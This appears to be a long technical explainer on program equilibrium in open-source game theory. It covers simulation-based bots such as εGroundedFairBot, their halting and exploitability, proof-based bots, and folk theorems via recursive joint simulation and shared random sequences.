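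These limits depend on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022) lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4. Defecting then gains 1, and the other program's defection lowers the deviator's payoff by 3 whether the deviator defects always or rarely, so both limits are 2/3. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 6 or more, no positive ε works, because defecting now and then gains at least 3 each time, while the expected loss is only 3(1 − ε). The exact-copy program still sustains cooperation in that game, because it always reacts to any change in the other program's text, while εGroundedFairBot reacts only to the actions it samples.

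The table shows what different values of ε mean in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| ε | Average simulations against a copy | Payoff of εGroundedFairBot against constant defection | Payoff of the constant defector | Best payoff from any deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.017 |
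| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.125 |

### Turning repeated-game policies into programs

εGroundedFairBot resembles tit for tat, a well-known policy for playing the prisoner's dilemma many times in a row. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the previous round. Oesterheld generalizes the idea to a program he calls εGroundedπBot, where π is a policy that specifies an opening action and a reply to each action the opponent might take. With probability ε, the program plays the opening action. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and plays π's reply to the result.

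The chain of simulations then works like a repeated game whose first round is the innermost run. In the example above, the simulated program 1 that drew 0.08 plays round 1, the simulated program 2 replies in round 2, and the real program 1 moves in round 3. The number of rounds has the same distribution as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. A program has no way to determine whether its action will count in the real game or is only part of a simulation, just as a player in such a repeated game cannot tell whether the current round is the last.

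Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of their policies. One of these is exploitability, or how much more the opponent can get than the player using the policy. Against tit for tat, a constant defector gets 5 more in the first round, and the two get equal payoffs in every later round. The repeated game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the advantage is 5ε per round. In the program game, the constant defector's expected payoff is 1 + 4ε and εGroundedFairBot's is 1 − ε, so the difference is also 5ε.

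Each program's action has the same distribution as that player's action in the last round of the repeated game. But the programs run separate chains of simulations, which can stop at different depths, while players in a repeated game always stop in the same round. The joint distribution of the two actions can therefore differ from that in the repeated game, which matters when payoffs depend on the combination of actions.

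In the coordination game, matching on A gives the players 2 and 1, and matching on B gives them 1 and 2. If both players follow the policy "open with A, then play the letter the opponent did not just play", they match in every round of the repeated game, alternating between A and B. With ε = 0.1, their expected payoffs in the last round are 1.53 and 1.47. Two programs that use this policy each play A with probability 0.53, but they do so independently, so they match only about half the time and their expected payoffs are 0.78 and 0.73.

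A policy can also be more forgiving than tit for tat, for example by responding to a defection with cooperation with probability g. A program with this policy punishes a defection with probability (1 − ε)(1 − g), so forgiveness weakens deterrence just as a larger ε does. With ε = 0.1, two such programs are in equilibrium in the usual prisoner's dilemma only if g is at most about 0.26. Filan made a similar point to Oesterheld, that a random chance of being more cooperative could be part of ε. Oesterheld replied that other games have many degrees of cooperation, where a program could always answer with slightly more cooperation than it saw.

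The policy can use only the opponent's last action, because each run starts at most one simulation and that simulation returns a single action. This rules out "win-stay, lose-switch", where a player repeats their own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. It also rules out grim trigger, which needs the whole history because it defects forever after one defection.

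A program would have to simulate itself as well as its opponent to compute its own previous action. If every run starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, the simulations multiply faster than they stop whenever ε is below 1/2. The same happens in a three-player game if each program simulates both of the others. Policies that depend on more than one previous action therefore need another way to control when the simulations stop.

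### What a small ε costs

Two copies of εGroundedFairBot can spend a long time simulating each other before they cooperate. Filan called this wasteful, since the running time grows as ε shrinks, while two identical proof-based programs need only the time it takes to find the proof. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a compiler could check whether the opponent is also an εGroundedπBot. If so, it could sample the length of the chain of simulations directly, take the opening action of whichever program would have stopped, and apply the two policies in turn. For two copies of εGroundedFairBot, the compiler can skip these steps and return "cooperate", because that is the opening action and each policy just copies the action it is given.

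The exact-copy program was fragile because it relied on recognizing the opponent's code. The shortcut relies on this too, but a compiler that fails to recognize the code can still run the simulations, which only takes longer.

Running time can still matter if there is a limit. Filan took part in a tournament of such programs whose rules disqualified any entry that ran too long. With ε = 0.01, the chance that a program needs 100 or more simulations is 37%. With ε = 0.1, the chance drops to about 1 in 38,000.

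An opponent can also limit how long it runs a simulation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which copies its opponent but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. If εGroundedFairBot is still running after a second, BudgetBot defects, even though neither program was written to exploit the other.

The post describes an attempt to avoid nested simulations by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it will not exploit a program it believes will cooperate. The first test runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates. εGroundedFairBot passes this test after two nested calls. But an opponent can detect the test by checking whether the program it faces ever looks at its opponent. It can then cooperate in the test and defect in the real game.

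The second test edited the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the tester with "cooperate", and then checked whether the edited program could still defect. The test fails when the tester meets a copy of itself, because the copy contains no such simulation to replace. The tester therefore cannot establish that the copy is nice, and both defect.

Raising ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the average number of simulations from 99 to 9 but raises a constant defector's advantage from 0.05 to 0.5. As long as ε is below 1/2, the constant defector would earn more by cooperating, so this exploitation matters mainly when opponents are careless or want to harm the other player.

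According to a comment on *Cooperative Oracles*, a forum post about bargaining, the post's ideas came from a search for an improvement on NicerBot that would cooperate with itself and never be exploited on average, "even by epsilon". In the post's method, each player names the outcomes in which they do not feel exploited. The procedure then picks an outcome that everyone named and that no other such outcome improves on for all players.

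In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player objects only to outcomes in which the other gets more. The acceptable outcomes are then those in which both cooperate with the same probability, and both players do best when that probability is 1. Plain copying has the same solutions, since its only condition is p = p, which any shared probability p satisfies. The procedure chooses the best of these solutions without needing ε. But it requires agents that can find out each other's action probabilities through something like a reflective oracle, and two programs that merely run each other don't have one.

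### Opponents that always cooperate

εGroundedFairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. Filan found this "pretty sad". He and Oesterheld discussed whether a program should try to take advantage of such opponents, and whether it could.

Oesterheld answers the first question by saying that it depends on where the opponent came from. It makes no sense to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. An opponent submitted by somebody who knows the theory may be different, because that person could have chosen the program at random from a hierarchy. The first program in the hierarchy always cooperates. The second cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with the first, the third checks how its opponent behaves against the second, and so on.

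Suppose the principal chooses these programs with probabilities ε, ε(1 − ε), ε(1 − ε)² and so on. A player who defects only against the first program, which always cooperates, gains 2 with probability ε. But the second program then defects against them, so they lose 3 with probability ε(1 − ε). Defecting this way doesn't raise their expected payoff if ε is at most 1/3, the same limit as for εGroundedFairBot.

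Real opponents may be less sophisticated. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in a tournament do nothing useful, and said that a principal who wants to win should mostly try to exploit those programs. He compared this to tit for tat, which also cooperates with players who always cooperate but is still a reasonable policy against strategic opponents. But in a repeated game, a player can defect once, say in round 20, and see how the opponent responds. A program gets only one real action, so it can't experiment first.

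The program would need to determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Simulation doesn't show this directly. The program can run the opponent against one that always defects, but the opponent may treat that program differently. A principal can add special checks, such as defecting against any program that never reads its input, but Oesterheld regards these as tricks rather than a principled solution.

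### Opponents that do not return an answer

A program that runs its opponent also depends on the opponent stopping. Against a program that loops forever, εGroundedFairBot halts only if it cooperates without running its opponent, which happens with probability ε.

An opponent that contains no endless loop can also keep εGroundedFairBot running forever. Suppose a cautious principal submits a program that runs its opponent twice and cooperates only if both runs cooperate. Each run of εGroundedFairBot starts the cautious program again with probability 1 − ε, and the cautious program then starts two more runs of εGroundedFairBot. If ε is below 1/2, the simulations may never end, even though both principals wanted to cooperate.

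How much this matters depends on the rules of the game. If a run that never halts counts as a default action, as Oesterheld allows, someone outside the programs has to decide when to stop waiting, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. Cooper and colleagues count a program as a possible deviation only if all the programs halt almost surely when it is played. Under that rule, a principal can't gain by submitting a program that doesn't halt, but the equilibrium doesn't protect against an opponent who submits one anyway.

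### Meeting programs that search for proofs

A principal who submits εGroundedFairBot may face a program that avoids an infinite loop in a different way, by trying to prove how its opponent will act. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld shows that the two kinds of program can cooperate under a few conditions.

The simplest proof-based program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. The argument relies on Löb's theorem: for any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they also prove P.

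Let P be the statement "εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot". The proof has four steps:

1. If P is provable, FairBot cooperates, because that is how it decides.
2. If FairBot cooperates, εGroundedFairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying.
3. The axioms therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P, so FairBot cooperates and εGroundedFairBot does the same.

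A variant by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against εGroundedFairBot, this proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because step 2 establishes the implication.

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit programs that always cooperate, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. εGroundedFairBot fails the second condition because even against that program it cooperates with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the condition, so that PrudentBot need only prove that the opponent defects against that program with probability at least θ.

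PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, suppose εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright when its first two random bits are both 0, so ε = 1/4. Against a program that always defects, it defects when the bits are 01, 10 or 11. PrudentBot can check these cases one by one and will cooperate if θ is 0.75 or less. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and εGroundedFairBot copies the defection three quarters of the time. This result assumes that arithmetic is consistent, because every statement would be provable from inconsistent axioms, so all the proof-based programs would always cooperate.

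When these conditions hold, any two of the four programs form an equilibrium and cooperate with each other. ε must also be positive and at most 2/3, an upper limit that follows from Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit would again be 1/3. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four.

FairBot as described might search forever, because no program can decide in general whether a statement is provable. The proofs leave out this practical difficulty. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and two such versions of FairBot still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Oesterheld's note sets these limits aside but mentions that they raise open problems for PrudentBot. In practice, εGroundedFairBot would also have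 to run the opponent's entire proof search each time it simulated the opponent.

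## Why three or more players need linked stopping times

If each run starts at most one more simulation, the chain eventually ends, however small ε is. In a three-player game, a program that checks both opponents starts two simulations, and independent random stopping then no longer guarantees that the simulations end unless ε is very large.

### How the simulations multiply

Suppose all three principals submit the obvious extension of εGroundedFairBot. With probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise, it runs both of the other programs and cooperates only if both runs cooperate. Each run draws its own random number, so the number of simulations grows on average by a factor of 2(1 − ε) at every level, or 1.8 when ε = 0.1.

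A growing average doesn't prove that the programs run forever, because a few enormous trees of simulations could account for it. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of halting directly. Let f(t) be the probability that a program halts with at most t levels of simulation below it. A program halts with no simulations if it cooperates outright, so f(0) = ε. To halt within t levels, it must either cooperate outright or start two simulations that both halt within t − 1 levels:

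f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)²

With ε = 0.1, the first four values of f(t) are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and 0.1110, and no later value exceeds 1/9. The limit x must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x², which has solutions x = 1 and x = ε/(1 − ε). Since f(t) starts at ε and never exceeds the smaller solution, the halting probability is ε/(1 − ε) whenever ε is below 1/2. The game has a result only if all three programs halt, and with private randomness they halt independently.

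| ε | One program halts | All three halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | about 1 time in 970,000 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1 time in 729 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

In the two-player game, a smaller ε made the programs slower but harder to exploit. With three players, a smaller ε makes them less likely to halt. At ε = 1/2 they halt almost surely, but the average number of simulations is still infinite, and a program that cooperates without simulating the others half the time is easy to exploit.

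The same method gives a general rule. If each run directly starts k simulations with probability aₖ, then

f(t) = a₀ + a₁ f(t − 1) + a₂ f(t − 1)² + …

The right-hand side, plotted against f(t − 1), is a curve that reaches 1 at f(t − 1) = 1, where its slope is the mean number of direct simulations. If that slope is greater than 1, the curve lies below the diagonal just to the left of 1, so f(t) levels off at a lower point where the curve crosses the diagonal. The programs therefore have a positive chance of never halting if each run directly starts more than one simulation on average. If n programs all simulate each other, ε must be at least (n − 2)/(n − 1) for them to halt with probability 1, which is 2/3 for four players and 8/9 for ten.

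### Simulating one opponent at random

A program can stay below this limit by simulating only one opponent. With probability ε it cooperates without simulating anyone, and otherwise it picks one of the other programs at random, runs it and copies the result. Each run starts 1 − ε simulations on average, so the programs halt almost surely.

Cooper and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough. In their three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2 instead. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4.

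Suppose principal 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that program 2 then defects. Program 2 runs program 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2. It runs program 3 equally often, and by symmetry program 3 also defects with probability p. Hence

p = (1 − ε)/2 × q + (1 − ε)/2 × p

which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Principal 1 gains 1 from each defection of their own and loses 1 from each defection by another player, so the expected change is q − 2p. This is zero or negative if ε is at most 1/3. With ε = 0.1, for example, the other two programs each defect with probability 0.82q, and principal 1 loses 0.64q by switching.

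A fixed ring also works, in which program 1 simulates program 2, program 2 simulates program 3, and program 3 simulates program 1. If program 1 defects with probability q, program 3 defects with probability (1 − ε)q and program 2 with probability (1 − ε)²q. Their combined defections deter principal 1 as long as ε is at most about 0.38.

Under either arrangement, a program can't tell which program started the defection. Program 2 may defect because it saw program 3 defect, when program 3 was only reacting to program 1. This doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defection hurts all the other players, including the one that started it.

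### When one player must know who defected first

Other games need a punishment with a particular target. Cooper and colleagues describe one in which player 1 can take 3 from either of the other players, but the money goes to the third player. Each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff:

| Action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 cooperates | +3 | +3 | +3 |
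| Player 2 defects | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Player 3 cooperates | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Player 3 defects | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Player 1 punishes player 3 | 0 | +3 | −3 |

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 alone defects, player 2 gets 11, a gain of 5. Player 3 can reduce that gain by 3 by defecting too, and player 1 can reduce it by another 3. Neither response alone cancels the gain, so both have to follow nearly every defection, and player 1 has to punish the right player.

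Suppose player 1's program simulates one of the others at random, and programs 2 and 3 simulate each other, all with ε = 0.1. Principal 2 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Program 3 copies the defection with probability 0.9q, which lowers principal 2's expected payoff by 2.7q. Program 1 simulates program 2 and sees it defect with probability 0.45q, and then punishes player 2. But with probability 0.405q it instead simulates program 3, sees it retaliate, and punishes player 3, which raises principal 2's payoff by 3. These two effects almost cancel, so player 1's punishments lower principal 2's expected payoff by only 0.135q. Principal 2 loses 2.835q in total but gains 5q from defecting, so the switch is profitable.

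Changing the odds doesn't help. Let player 1's program run program 2 with probability w₂ and program 3 with probability w₃, and suppose program 3 retaliates every time it can. Principal 2's losses are then at most 3q + 3(w₂ − w₃)q, which reaches 5q only if w₂ exceeds w₃ by at least 2/3. Deterring principal 3 would require w₃ to exceed w₂ by at least 2/3, and both conditions can't hold. Punishing whichever player was *not* seen defecting leads to the same contradiction with the roles reversed, and always punishing the same player would reward the other for defecting.

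Player 1's program could even run both of the others. Player 1's own payoff doesn't depend on player 1's action, so no other program needs to simulate program 1, and the simulations would still end. But if principal 2 defects rarely, two separate runs hardly ever show both programs defecting. They show program 2 defecting alone about as often as program 3 retaliating alone, and w₂ − w₃ is still 0. Program 1 can't tell who defected first, whereas in a repeated game player 1 would look up who defected in the earlier round.

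### One stopping signal for each depth

The trees of simulations can grow without limit because each run decides independently at random whether to stop. After k levels in a three-player game there can be 2^k runs, and the tree ends at that level only if all of them stop. If each run stops with probability ε = 0.1, the chance that eight runs all stop is one in 100 million. If a single random draw decided for all the runs at the same depth, the chance would be one in ten, however many runs there were.

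With linked draws, the average number of simulations at depth k is still 2^k(1 − ε)^k, because each simulation is as likely to run as before. But now either all the simulations at that depth run or none do, and the chance that they run is (1 − ε)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. The programs therefore halt almost surely for any positive ε.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses linked stopping in games where players have private information. In one example, country 1 offers to split a disputed territory without knowing how strong country 2's army is, and a low offer leads to war if the army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 2 wants to reveal its information only if country 1 is committed to splitting the territory fairly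 and not attacking.

Their first theorem concerns abstract commitment devices like those of Kalai and colleagues. In equilibrium, these devices can produce any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and that leave each player at least as well off as under punishment, whatever that player privately knows. The punishers share what they know with each other but not with the player who deviated, and they may coordinate their punishing actions.

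The devices recognize each other by identity, so they are as fragile as the exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that responds to what the other programs do. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the details. A shared device monitors the chain of program calls and draws one number between 0 and 1 for each depth. A call can read the numbers for its own depth and the next depth down. It cannot read its depth, because a program that could detect it was at the top could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

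Other programs can ask this program for two things:

- When asked for an action, it first checks whether all the other programs reveal their private information, and punishes if any doesn't. If they all do, it plays its part of the agreement outright when the number for its depth is below ε. Otherwise it runs the others and plays its part only if they play theirs.
- When asked for its private information, it reveals this outright if the number for its depth is below ε. Otherwise it reveals the information only to players who reveal theirs and whose actions fit the agreement.

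Two low numbers in a row are enough to end the simulations. One isn't, because a request for an action always leads to requests for information one level down. The chance of two in a row is ε² for each separate pair of depths, so it happens eventually with probability 1. With ε = 0.1, it takes 110 depths on average. If one principal has switched programs, the proof uses three low numbers in a row. The program also cuts short some of its calls, so it occasionally punishes a player who would have cooperated.

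DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these programs form an approximate equilibrium for any number of players, provided that a principal who switches chooses a program that halts whenever the programs it calls do. No principal can gain more than δ by switching alone, where

δ = (highest payoff in the base game) × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

With ε = 0.1, this bound is 23% of the highest payoff, and with ε = 0.01 it is 2%. The slack exists because a deviator escapes punishment if either of the first two numbers is below ε. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this slack as a drawback of responding to behavior rather than to exact text.

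The construction needs a trusted outside source of randomness to coordinate the players' actions, although the 2023 paper notes that the players could all observe a natural source instead. It also needs an outside stopping device, which a natural source could not replace because the device has to track how deep each call is and keep this secret. Sharing source code may also expose the private information that the programs are supposed to protect. One suggestion is for AI agents to put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only the results. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more.

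According to Cooper and colleagues, the programs must also return the mixed strategies they play, and other programs must be able to read those probabilities. In the 2022 version, a program returns a definite action once the shared signal is known. In either case, a program can tell from a single run whether another is keeping to the agreement, so it has to look only one level down and needs only two responses, to play its part or to punish.

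### Simulating the whole interaction

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids the tree by giving the players a device that takes everyone's code, simulates the game, and shows every player the result before they act.

A single simulation of this kind doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have just watched a simulation know that they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. The simulated players therefore have to watch a simulation too, and so do the players inside that one. To stop this from going on forever, the device refuses each request with a small probability, say 1%. It works as follows:

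1. The device either refuses or starts a complete simulation of the game, in which the simulated players use the same device.
2. Once it refuses, the players at the deepest level act without having seen anything.
3. The players one level up see those actions and then act. Each level above sees the full record of all the levels below it.
4. The real players see the whole record and act last, and only their actions determine the payoffs.

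The device runs all the players together, so each simulation starts at most one more, however many players there are. The mean number of direct simulations is 0.99, just below the limit of 1. Players at the same level also see the same record, so they never disagree about what happened first.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a repeated game. As with εGroundedπBot, the deepest simulation corresponds to round 1 and the real game to the last round. If the device agrees to simulate with probability p each time, the real game is round k + 1 with probability p^k(1 − p). This is also the weight of round k + 1 in an infinitely repeated game in which players value each round p times as much as the one before. Any set of strategies therefore yields the same expected payoffs in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games applies here too. For any number of players, any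 feasible payoffs that are strictly individually rational can be achieved in equilibrium if p is close enough to 1.

The equivalence also holds from a player's own point of view. A player who has seen the record knows how many simulations are below but not how many are above. Under most of the methods philosophers have proposed for such cases, the player should assign probability 1 − p to this being the real game. If p = 0.99, defecting has a 1% chance of bringing a direct gain, and otherwise the players above will see the defection and respond.

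This solves the problem in the game where player 1 has to punish whoever defected first, because player 1 can tell from the record who that was. Suppose player 1 punishes the first defector in every later round, and players 2 and 3 defect for good once either has defected. If player 2 always defects, it gets 11 in the first round and 5 in every later one (8 from defecting, minus 3 from the punishment). Its expected payoff is 11(1 − p) + 5p = 11 − 6p, which is no better than the 6 from cooperating if p is at least 5/6. With p = 0.99, the expected payoff is 5.06.

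As in other folk theorems, bad outcomes can also be equilibria. Kovarik and colleagues describe a threat that forces one player to accept being defected against whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. They expect such equilibria to matter little in practice, because players must agree to use the device and will probably do so only if they all expect to gain.

The theorem assumes that the device exists and that players can't distinguish its simulations from reality. Kovarik and colleagues give a case where both conditions are easy to meet. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does, and they authorize a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. They send her programs that read a list of earlier donations and return an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her own computer and pays what the top-level programs return. The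 programs' only input is the list, so they can't distinguish a simulation from the run that determines the payment. If the programs had to make the payments through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. The paper mentions that cryptography might let the players run the device jointly without Cecile, but leaves this to future work.

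The number of simulations must also have no known maximum. A player who sees a record of the maximum length knows that the game is real. In the prisoner's dilemma, that player defects, so the players one level down have nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation at every level down to the deepest. Some other games still allow better outcomes with a fixed limit, just as they do when repeated a fixed number of times.

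Kovarik and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had proved a full folk theorem for more than two players with any robust kind of program equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton's result comes close, but their equilibrium is approximate and depends on a device that monitors the programs' calls. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as a decentralized form of joint simulation, because the programs themselves link their stopping times by reading a shared random sequence.

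## The folk theorem for simulating programs with a shared random sequence

When every program receives the same random sequence, the programs can stop their simulations together without an outside device. Cooper and colleagues use this in their correlated εGroundedπBot, which can simulate any number of opponents over many earlier rounds and still halt almost surely. Any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and strictly individually rational can be achieved in an equilibrium of these programs. The principals don't have to submit identical program texts, because the programs respond only to what the others do.

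### The program line by line

Each program receives the other players' code, the shared sequence and a private sequence. Player i's program works as follows:

```
1  T = number of terms in the shared sequence before the first below ε
2  for each round t from 1 to T:
3      for each player j, including player i:
4          run j's program on the shared sequence without its first
           T + 1 − t terms, and record the result as j's action in round t
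5  return the action that policy π prescribes for this record
```

Line 1 sets the time step T, which equals k with probability ε(1 − ε)^k. Lines 2 to 4 build a record of T earlier rounds. Removing terms from the front of the sequence moves the first term below ε closer to the start, so the simulated programs have smaller time steps than the program that runs them. In line 5, the policy chooses an action based on the record. It may also use the first number of the shared sequence as a common coin, or draw a random number privately.

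Suppose three principals submit this program with ε = 0.1 and a policy that cooperates unless somebody has defected earlier. If the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, program 1 does the following:

1. It finds that the third term is the first below 0.1. Two terms come before it, so T = 2.
2. For round 1, it removes two terms and runs all three programs on the sequence that begins with 0.04. Each of them has time step 0, so it simulates nobody and cooperates.
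3. For round 2, it removes one term and runs all three programs on the sequence that begins 0.35, 0.04. Each has time step 1, so it first runs everyone on the sequence that begins with 0.04. Everyone cooperates there, so it cooperates too.
4. The record now shows two rounds of cooperation, and program 1 cooperates in the real game.

Programs 2 and 3 receive the same sequence, so they build the same record of how many rounds there were and what each player did in them. Two of Oesterheld's original εGroundedπBots instead run separate chains, which can differ in both respects. The record also contains each player's own past actions and goes back to the first round. Unlike the original program, Programs 2 and 3 can therefore use grim trigger or win-stay, lose-switch as their policy.

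### What a simulated program cannot find out

A program that receives the sequence 0.35, 0.04, … can determine that its time step is 1, but not whether the real sequence begins with 0.35 or another program has removed 0.62, or a hundred other terms, from the front. The terms are independent, so the remaining ones give no information about those removed. The program also receives the same code in both cases, so it behaves in a simulation exactly as it would in the real game with that sequence.

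DiGiovanni and Clifton's device had to keep each program's depth secret. Here a program may count the rounds before its own, because only the number of rounds after it has to stay hidden. Removing terms from the front of the sequence hides that number.

Suppose principal 3 tries to exploit the count by submitting a program that defects at time step 1 and otherwise cooperates. The defection affects the payoffs if the real time step is 1, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the real time step is 2 or more, which happens with probability 0.81, the other programs see the defection in their record of round 2 before they act. They are therefore nine times as likely to see the defection in advance as principal 3 is to profit from it. This ratio is (1 − ε)/ε at every time step, so principal 3 can't improve it by defecting at a different one.

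### Why the simulations end

Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs halt almost surely against each other, even if the principals choose different values of ε. Take the smallest of those values, and let D be the number of terms before the first one below it. The proof follows D down the tree of simulations:

1. D is finite with probability 1, because every term has the same positive chance of being below the smallest ε.
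2. A term below the smallest ε is below every program's ε, so no program's time step is greater than D. Each program therefore starts a finite number of simulations.
3. Every simulation removes at least one term and at most D terms, so D is smaller for the simulated program than for the one that runs it.
4. When D is 0, every program returns its opening action without simulating anyone.

One low number ends every branch that reaches it, so the tree is at most D levels deep. Since each program in the tree also starts finitely many simulations, the whole tree is finite.

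If a principal switches to a very different program, the other programs still halt against it as long as it does not run itself against the same opponents, starts only finitely many simulations of the submitted programs, and halts whenever those simulations do. It must also pass on the shared sequence after removing at most a fixed number c of its leading terms. A further condition rules out programs that pick out extremely unusual sequences, such as one whose terms never fall below ε. A plain copier that passes on the whole sequence meets these conditions with c = 0.

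To prove this, Cooper and colleagues consider a run of c + 1 low numbers in the sequence. When the unusual program first passes on one of these terms, the program that receives it stops at once. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, any two neighbouring terms are both low with probability 1/100, so such a pair almost surely occurs eventually.

### Running time with and without stored results

Although the tree is always finite, it can be enormous. With three players and a common ε, a program at time step T makes all the runs it would make at time step T − 1, plus three runs for the latest round. Each of those three programs is itself at time step T − 1 and starts a full tree of its own. If N(T) is the total number of runs, then

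N(T) = N(T − 1) + 3(1 + N(T − 1)) = 4N(T − 1) + 3

Since N(0) = 0, the total is 4^T − 1.

| Time step | Runs in the whole tree | Different runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,023 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,048,575 | 30 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 60 |

With ε = 0.1, each time step is 0.9 times as likely as the one before but requires about four times as many runs. It therefore contributes about 3.6 times as much to the average number of runs, which is infinite as a result. Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever at least two programs have ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite for every program except one with ε = 1, which never simulates.

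Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. A program that receives the same code and the same sequences always returns the same result, so a simulator can store the result and reuse it (memoization). With n players and a common time step T, there are at most nT different runs. When ε = 0.1, the average time step is 9, so three players need 27 different runs on average. Storing results would not help if every simulation drew fresh random numbers, because no two runs would then have the same input.

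With storage, the expected running time is finite and grows no faster than a power of 1/ε if the policies run in polynomial time. If a policy takes time proportional to the length of the record, for example to look for the first defection, the expected total grows no faster than 1/ε². These results assume that comparing a random number with ε takes no time, although in principle a program might have to read arbitrarily many digits to do it.

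### A symbol in place of private coin flips

When program 1 simulates program 2, it has to pass on numbers from its own private sequence. If the simulated program used them to choose an action, programs 1 and 3 might record different actions for program 2. Program 1 would also pass the same private numbers to every program it simulates, so their simulated actions could be correlated in ways that their real actions are not.

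Cooper and colleagues solve this with a special command for running programs. If program j reads a private number during the run, the command returns the symbol Rⱼ instead of an action. Passing the private sequence to another program without reading it doesn't trigger the symbol. The command checks only whether the program reads private numbers, even though those numbers may not affect its action. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether they affect its action.

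Until a program reads its first private number, its behavior depends only on its code and the shared sequence, which are the same for every simulator. So in any given round, either every simulator records the symbol Rⱼ or none does.

Policies can then punish private randomising itself. A program that uses its private random numbers to defect 1% of the time would look like one that always cooperates in 99% of ordinary simulations. With the special command, Rⱼ appears every time the program uses its private numbers, even when it would have cooperated. Principals can still randomise using the shared sequence, but the others then see the resulting actions in their records.

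Filan doubted that principals would agree on this rule, since people may feel that their private random numbers are their own business. Oesterheld thought this was reasonable, and said that whether to punish private draws should depend on how much harm they can do. Suppose there are 20 resources that a player could steal, and the others can only prevent the theft by guarding the right one. A player who chooses among them privately is suspicious. But a player who chooses a password has a good reason to do so privately, because the others could predict a password chosen with shared numbers. Under the scheme, players would deal with this by punishing anyone who uses the password to break in, though Filan pointed out that the break-in might also be part of the equilibrium.

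### The match with a repeated game

Suppose all programs but one are correlated εGroundedπBots with the same ε, and the remaining one is any program they halt against. Cooper and colleagues prove that the principals' expected payoffs then equal those in the last round of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. All players see a common random number in each round. Each player may hide their action from the others, who then see only the symbol.

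Three facts make the two games match:

- T + 1 has the same distribution as the number of rounds in the repeated game.
- Given that there are at least t earlier rounds, the record of the first t rounds has the same distribution as the history of the repeated game, and it doesn't depend on how many more rounds follow.
- Once the record and the first shared number are fixed, the programs' actions are independent, as they would be for players who have seen the same history.

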